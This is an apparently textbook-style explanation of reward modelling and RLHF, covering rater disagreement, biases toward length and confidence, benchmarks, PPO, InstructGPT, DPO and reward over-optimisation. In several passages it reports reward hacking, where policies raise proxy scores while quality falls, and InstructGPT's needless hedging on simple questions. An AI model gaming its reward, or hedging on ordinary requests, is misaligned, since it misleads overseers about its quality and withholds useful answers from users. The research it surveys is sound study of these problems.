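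The company can therefore use the scores to pick the best of five drafts of one answer. But a rule such as "send anything above 2 straight to the client" has no basis in the training data. Similar questions may well get scores in a similar range because one network scores the answers to every prompt, but the loss doesn't require this.

### What one choice leaves open

Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. It was correct, but also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these mattered. If correct answers in the data are usually longer, a reward model can predict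 many choices from length alone.

People don't always repeat their own choices either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that no reward model could predict such choices perfectly.

### Raters who want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of responses. Raters picked different winners in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

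In the disputed pairs that the researchers examined by hand, the amount of detail played a part more often than errors did. Detail was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. For example, one request asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long, both acceptable lengths.

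Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 pairs. They recruited specialists for science and coding, which probably helped. They also collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. After similar cleaning, they report 0.878 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 is far lower, but it includes the discarded pairs and infers preferences from separate ratings. The high figures therefore describe the cleaned data, and the discarded pairs may include the questions on which a company's lawyers have different preferences.

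A single score can't represent such a split. Suppose 60% of the lawyers want short answers and 40% want full explanations, and each lawyer picks the favoured style 88% of the time. The short answer wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of all choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices scores the short answer about 0.3 higher. The gap would be the same if every lawyer picked the short answer 58% of the time, so a trainer who sees only the score can't tell that 40% of the lawyers will be unhappy with short answers.

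In Zhang and colleagues' tests, standard reward models often scored one answer well above the other even when people disagreed about which was better. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred different answers. The researchers then trained models on every rater's label to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. This improved the detection of disputed pairs by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A contract assistant could ask the user how much detail they want when the distribution is wide.

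### Fluency, confidence and length

Raters can legitimately disagree about taste, but they can also choose a wrong answer because it reads well. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people without medical training rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. A rater who hasn't seen the lease amendment could easily choose a polished draft that says sixty days over a clumsy one that correctly says ninety. The company should therefore give raters the contract as well as the two drafts.

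Reward models also tend to favour answers that sound confident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five favoured the one without the hedge. A contract assistant trained on such scores could learn not to say when the documents leave a question open.

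A preference for longer answers is the best-known bias in reward models, and people share it up to a point. *Cheems* (2025) reports that human raters tended to favour the longer of two answers when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. Some preference for longer answers is reasonable because they often contain more information, so Fein and colleagues looked for cases where length outweighed correctness.

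One test of length bias used three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. A model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older reward model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models more often scored the wrong answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

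Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by editing the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the average activation for concise answers from the average for padded ones, which gives a direction p associated with padding. They then removed that component from each activation h before the final layer computed the score:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

This works when a bias corresponds to roughly one direction, as length does. It worked poorly for flattery and for bias toward particular models' styles. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other surface features that can raise scores.

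An easier fix is to subtract points for every token during reinforcement learning. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a model with 3 billion weights, its answers became shorter. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. The reward model gave higher scores to confident answers as well as long ones, so training with the length penalty increased confidence instead. Trainers who correct for length should therefore also check the accuracy and confidence of the new policy's outputs.

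### Crowd workers and experts

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of lay and expert raters because two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged every pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Whose Gold?* (Anik Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. The overall rate could be higher, since these were probably the easier pairs.

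Ranking six language models by either group's choices gave the same order, because many of the differences between the groups cancelled out. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it may learn differences that cancel out in a ranking, although Jha did not test this.

Crowd workers can also be more generous than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and the median kappa between the two groups was 0.33.

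Model judges tend to agree with lay raters, so replacing people with a model judge doesn't solve the problem. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a model judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time on dietetics and mental health, and with specialists less often. A company that uses a model judge in place of its lawyers risks getting a reward model that scores legal work as a layperson would.

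Experts don't always agree, however. The two experts in MultiPref gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide, but their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

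In interviews, each psychiatrist defended a consistent approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. Averaging their ratings would produce a target that matches none of their views. With only three raters, the study can't show how common such disagreements are, but it shows that qualifications alone don't guarantee agreement.

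For the contract assistant, the company could sensibly ask lawyers to judge whether an answer's reading of the clause is correct, and ask the assistant's future users to judge whether the answer is in a useful form. It should also keep each rater's label so that it can later distinguish disagreement among raters from a weak preference.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the better answer the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) popularised this approach with pairs of answers on chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the top models scored above 95%, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that formatting could reveal the better answer, since in the mathematics questions the correct solution put its result in a box and the wrong one put it under a heading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among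 the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

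How well these benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. One use is best-of-n sampling, where a language model generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers to each question in standard tests. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

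Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy, which started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, because they came from a different base or post-trained model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

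Another difficulty is that the policy changes during training while the benchmark's answers stay the same. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept updating a reward model on the policy's latest outputs, using the reward model's own scores as labels. The reward model's average over six benchmarks rose only from 76.0 to 77.3, while the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%. So a small gain on reward model benchmarks can accompany a more noticeable gain in the policy. The opposite can also happen when training optimizes the score too aggressively.

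### Reward models that write an analysis first

A standard reward model produces a score without an explanation. A generative reward model first writes an analysis, for example that draft B cites the original clause but misses the amendment, and then gives a score or names a winner. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the human choice. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative reward models are often better than standard ones built on the same language model at picking the best solution to a reasoning problem.

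The advantage varies by task. On RewardBench 2, a standard reward model with only 8 billion weights had the best average, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 79.5% as a judge. But Gemini did much better in mathematics, scoring 89.8% against the reward model's 77.6%.

Writing an analysis also takes time. Comparing every pair among eight drafts takes 28 analyses, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while a standard model needs eight scores. Using both orders is worth the extra time, because swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdicts of Jha's three judges on 24% to 45% of pairs.

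A written analysis also lets researchers check whether a correct choice has good reasons behind it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (ACL 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues did this with human raters' explanations for the HelpSteer3 data. They split each explanation into separate points and asked 19 models to choose an answer and list five reasons. Another model then matched these reasons to the human points, using each reason at most once. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that a model found.

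One request was for advertisements for a game called Tips, each at most 100 characters long and mentioning the idea of playing in advance. The human rater preferred answer B, noting that answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of these four points while o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. Across the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the human rater's, was almost 50% lower.

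Correctly choosing the better of two answers is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose correctly while giving a flawed critique, but rarely reached the right result in mathematics through invalid reasoning.

Training only on the verdict made the problem worse. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, it lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so that a model had to get both right. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2%, and the larger model averaged 84.6% on two reward-model benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when trained on verdicts alone.

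On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined reward had a win rate of 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with verdicts alone. On other difficult prompts, the gain was two points, and the margins of error overlapped.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results are what one would expect from a model that has learned shortcuts, and are not evidence of an intent to deceive. Their measure also gives a model no credit for pointing out a real flaw that the human rater didn't mention, which may partly explain why even the best models scored only about 0.4. For the contract assistant, this kind of training would require the lawyers to write down why they chose each draft, as the HelpSteer3 raters did for their choices in one or two sentences.

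## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training against the score

Once the company has a reward model, it can use the scores to train the contract assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The KL penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training looks for the policy that maximises

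E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and β sets the price of drifting. Without the second term, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give another reason for it, which is that it discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer too early.

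The best possible policy has an exact formula. Written out in full, the objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm, and the bracket becomes −β log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))). The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

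The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

Suppose the assistant can give only three answers to the question about the warehouse lease. The first says sixty days and scores 0, the second says ninety days without mentioning the amendment and scores 1, and the third cites the amendment and scores 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β at 1, the products are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, or 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives the second row of this table:

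| Policy | Sixty days | Ninety days | Ninety days, citing the amendment | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

A policy that always gave the third answer would score 2, but its KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.30. At β = 1, its score minus the KL penalty would be −0.30, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's result.

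Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies every product and the total Z by the same factor, so the optimum doesn't change. Comparisons determine a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to such a constant, which is therefore harmless here. In the formula, training reweights what the reference model might already write, which is another way to see why SFT usually comes first.

In practice, β is often much smaller than in the table. At β = 0.05, a score gap of 0.8 between two drafts multiplies their relative odds by e¹⁶, or about nine million. The exact optimum would then put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answers, so the result also depends on when training stops.

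### How PPO works

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Most early RLHF projects used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to approach it in small steps. One round works as follows, with settings from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

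1. The policy writes one answer to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The trainer subtracts β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's, token by token, with β at 0.02.
3. A fourth model, the value network, estimates at each token how well the answer will turn out. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage, A.
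4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within a limit.
5. The trainer discards the answers, and the updated policy writes new ones.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 1.2. The policy gives that answer a probability of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for the reference model. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.05, which leaves a reward of about 1.15. If the value network predicted 0.90, the advantage is about 0.25 and training makes the answer more likely. Training would make it less likely if the prediction were 1.40.

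The limit in step 4 works through the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. This keeps one batch of lucky scores from changing the policy too much, but ten batches in a row could still take the token to 0.62. The clip compares the policy with its own previous version, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model and so discourages drift over the whole run.

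PPO needs a lot of memory because it has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) also describes the training as often unstable. Stiennon and colleagues found that sharing weights between the policy and the value network harmed the policy, because early updates to the value estimates partly destroyed what it had learned in pretraining. A later algorithm, GRPO, drops the value network and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

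Reinforcement learning still takes far less computing than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took about 12 times as much computing as SFT, but under 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models for a single application, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR", a summary of a sentence or two. The team collected 123,169 posts with such summaries, about two thirds of them on relationships.

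The researchers first used SFT on the posters' own summaries. Paid raters then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with them. In one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

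Raters preferred summaries from the RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion weights did better still. Its summaries were also longer, which explains about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. After a correction for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

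The policy had moved a long way from the SFT model to achieve this. The KL divergence between the two was 14, so a typical summary was about 1.2 million times as likely under the new policy as under the SFT model. But over 40 tokens, this is a factor of only 1.4 per token.

The researchers then gave the models news articles, without any further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and all the models here have 6.7 billion weights:

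| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| Base model, with news examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| The first three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The preference for longer summaries makes the table hard to interpret. Judging by how each model's scores rose with length, the extra 48 characters could account for between a fifth and a half of the RLHF model's lead over the Reddit SFT model. The highlights are also a weak standard, since they often left out a key point or added facts that weren't in the article. But some of the lead probably reflects better summarising. Imitating Reddit users taught the SFT model little that was useful for news, while the raters' idea of a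 good summary seems to have carried over to news articles. Similarly, a company whose lawyers compare answers about leases could hope that the training also improves the assistant's answers about supply contracts.

The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than example answers. The raters worked for thousands of hours, while the SFT models learned only from what Reddit users had already written. A fair test would have required paying the raters to write good summaries for the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided it would cost too much. Reinforcement learning for the larger model also took about 320 GPU-days.

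### InstructGPT: general requests and lost skills

For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to many kinds of requests, most of them from its customers. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so this gave far more comparisons than prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

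Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion weights, to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the base GPT-3 model with 175 billion. People who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so the policy had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who supplied that data.

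InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had probably learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

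Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several older tasks. These are the results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
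| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows InstructGPT, which the team also trained to predict tokens of ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This extra training recovered most of the losses without lowering raters' preference for the model. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5, but the SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

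Ouyang and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty did not fully restore these skills in their smallest model. They used GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β to 100 times its usual value, which also made the reward fall sharply. The skills probably didn't fully return because trainers measure the penalty on the policy's answers to the training prompts. If none of those prompts involves translating from French, a change in how the policy translates does not affect the penalty. A company that trains its assistant only on questions about contracts should therefore test the other skills it cares about, regardless of the KL divergence.

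### Advertising text on Facebook

Raters' preferences are only a stand-in for what an application is meant to achieve. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) replaced these preferences with a measure of commercial results. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests other versions of their ad text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of one ad.

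The existing tool used a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights. Meta had trained it by SFT on ads rewritten by either a larger model or contractors, with instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". The researchers then used records of ads that advertisers had run in several versions, with the same picture and target audience but different wording. In each pair of versions, the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) counted as preferred. This gave about 7 million pairs without any paid raters.

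The reward model trained on these pairs picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the labels. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one comes out ahead about 29% of the time. The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted the click-through rate of a single text, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

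They then trained the SFT model with PPO, subtracting a length penalty and the KL penalty from the reward. The reward rose reliably, but after a while the model began to write irrelevant or repetitive text. To decide when to stop, they used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements.

The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave about half of them the new model, AdLlama, and the rest the SFT model. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click-through rates, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296). In absolute terms, it was about 3.3% rather than 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the relative increase, so the evidence for some improvement is fairly good, but the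 size of the improvement is uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, though not more ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so having more versions could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. The 6.7% increase measures the total effect of giving advertisers a different tool, which is what Meta needed to know, but it doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more versions.

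Clicks are also a proxy. Advertisers mostly want sales, but sales are too rare to give a usable signal for each text. The reward also didn't measure whether a text kept the tone the advertiser had asked for. A contract assistant could collect similar data by recording which drafts the lawyers send unchanged, but this would also be a proxy, because a busy lawyer may send a draft without checking the clause.

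### More information or a better method?

In all three experiments, the RLHF model learned from information that the SFT model never received. Stiennon and colleagues added 65,000 comparisons, OpenAI added rankings for 33,000 prompts, and Meta added millions of records of what people clicked on. The results show that this information is valuable and that RLHF can use it, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning itself.

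Wang, Wong and Belkin came closer to separating the two by using the same 100,000 example answers for both methods. For SFT, the model imitated the examples. For reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate model scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the example's. That score was the reward. Starting from the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, SFT reached a win rate of 21.0% on AlpacaEval and reinforcement learning reached 26.3%. Applying one after the other gave 30.7%.

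So reinforcement learning can get more out of the same examples, at least when a judge model assesses general helpfulness. But with another set of examples, SFT raised the same model's score on a coding test from 56.7% to 65.2%, while reinforcement learning with the same text-comparing model left it unchanged. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the text-comparing model adds some knowledge beyond the examples.

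### DPO: learning from the pairs directly

A company that wants to use its lawyers' comparisons may not have the equipment or expertise for PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim for the same optimum without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

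r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so it cancels. The table for the lease question shows this. At β = 1, the probability of the plain ninety-day answer rose from 0.30 to 0.38, and that of the sixty-day answer fell from 0.60 to 0.28. The difference log(0.38/0.30) − log(0.28/0.60) is 1.00, which equals the gap between their scores.

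Any policy therefore implies a set of scores, and a trainer can fit these to the lawyers' choices as if they came from a reward model. Putting them into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen draft and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.22 if β is 1, but only to 0.63 if β is 0.1, and training continues to move the two probabilities apart. To match a score gap of 0.8 with β at 0.1, the odds between the two drafts have to change by a factor of about 3,000. As with PPO, a small β allows the policy to move much further from the reference model.

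The update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it runs much like SFT. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that, with models of up to 6 billion weights, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO made RLHF-style training practical for many groups that could not have run PPO.

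### What fixed pairs leave out

DPO and PPO are equivalent, as the derivation suggests, only when there is enough data to cover every answer that matters. DPO usually trains on pairs fixed before training begins, so it gets no feedback on the new answers the policy writes as it changes. PPO uses the reward model to score those new answers throughout training.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen draft changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the chosen draft becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the loss still falls. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones no lawyer has compared, such as answers that cite a nonexistent amendment. PPO would sample such an answer and could lower its probability if the reward model scored it poorly, but the reward model could also miss the mistake.

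The problem gets worse when the pairs come from a different model, because the policy might never have written either answer. If the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model's outputs at least resemble the data.

Comparisons between DPO and PPO need care because, as *DDO-RM* (2026) points out, a method with an explicit reward model has information that DPO lacks. A fair test of two methods that both use a reward model would give them the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers.

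*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separated the DPO loss from the use of fixed pairs. It compared offline DPO, an online version that builds new pairs from the current policy's answers, and GRPO, on both open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. A "semi-online" version, in which the model that writes the answers gets the latest weights only periodically, performed almost as well as the fully online methods.

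Offline DPO's weakness therefore seems to come mainly from its old data, and less from using DPO's update instead of GRPO's. But with online DPO, people, a reward model or a program must judge each new pair. Online DPO still avoids the value network, but it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

Offline DPO makes most sense when the company has comparisons between drafts from its own SFT model, a small budget and no reliable way to score new drafts. It is probably good enough for teaching the contract assistant a preferred length or tone, since the policy doesn't have to change much. Online training is better when there is a reliable scorer and the assistant has to improve at something it still often gets wrong, such as finding amendments. The semi-online result suggests a compromise. The company could run DPO on the first set of comparisons, have the updated assistant write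 new drafts, and ask the lawyers to compare those before the next round.

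## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and the work gets worse

Meta's researchers had to choose when to stop training their ad-writing model because its text became irrelevant and repetitive while the reward was still rising. This is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as the stage at which raising the proxy score lowers the true quality. The closely related term "reward hacking" usually means that a policy has learned to raise its score without doing better work.

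### Over-optimisation, overfitting and badly chosen goals

Suppose the better drafts in the lawyers' comparisons usually cited more clauses. The reward model learns to score drafts with more citations higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the contract assistant to add citations, until it cites six clauses where only one applies. The reward model's rule worked well on the original drafts, but none of them had six citations.

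Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation. An overfitted reward model has memorised its training pairs and predicts new choices badly, so a test on held-out pairs of the same kind reveals the fault. A reward model can pass that test and still fail on the unusual drafts that a policy produces after long training.

A badly chosen goal is a separate problem. If the company asked its lawyers which draft a client would find more reassuring, even a perfect reward model would teach the assistant to play down risks. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the lawyers would be answering the wrong question.

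### Measuring the decline with a simulated judge

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers need many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-weight one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

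They tried two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. R is the score minus the initial policy's average, so it starts at zero. The reinforcement learning formula probably doesn't hold very close to the initial policy, where its slope would be infinite.

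The best-of-n curve is ad − bd², and its slope is a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is also known exactly, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 as an illustration gives these results:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 0.8 |
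| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the decline after it is more gradual because log d grows slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still predicted the scores well. That test makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

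One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which also had a good gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

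Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality.

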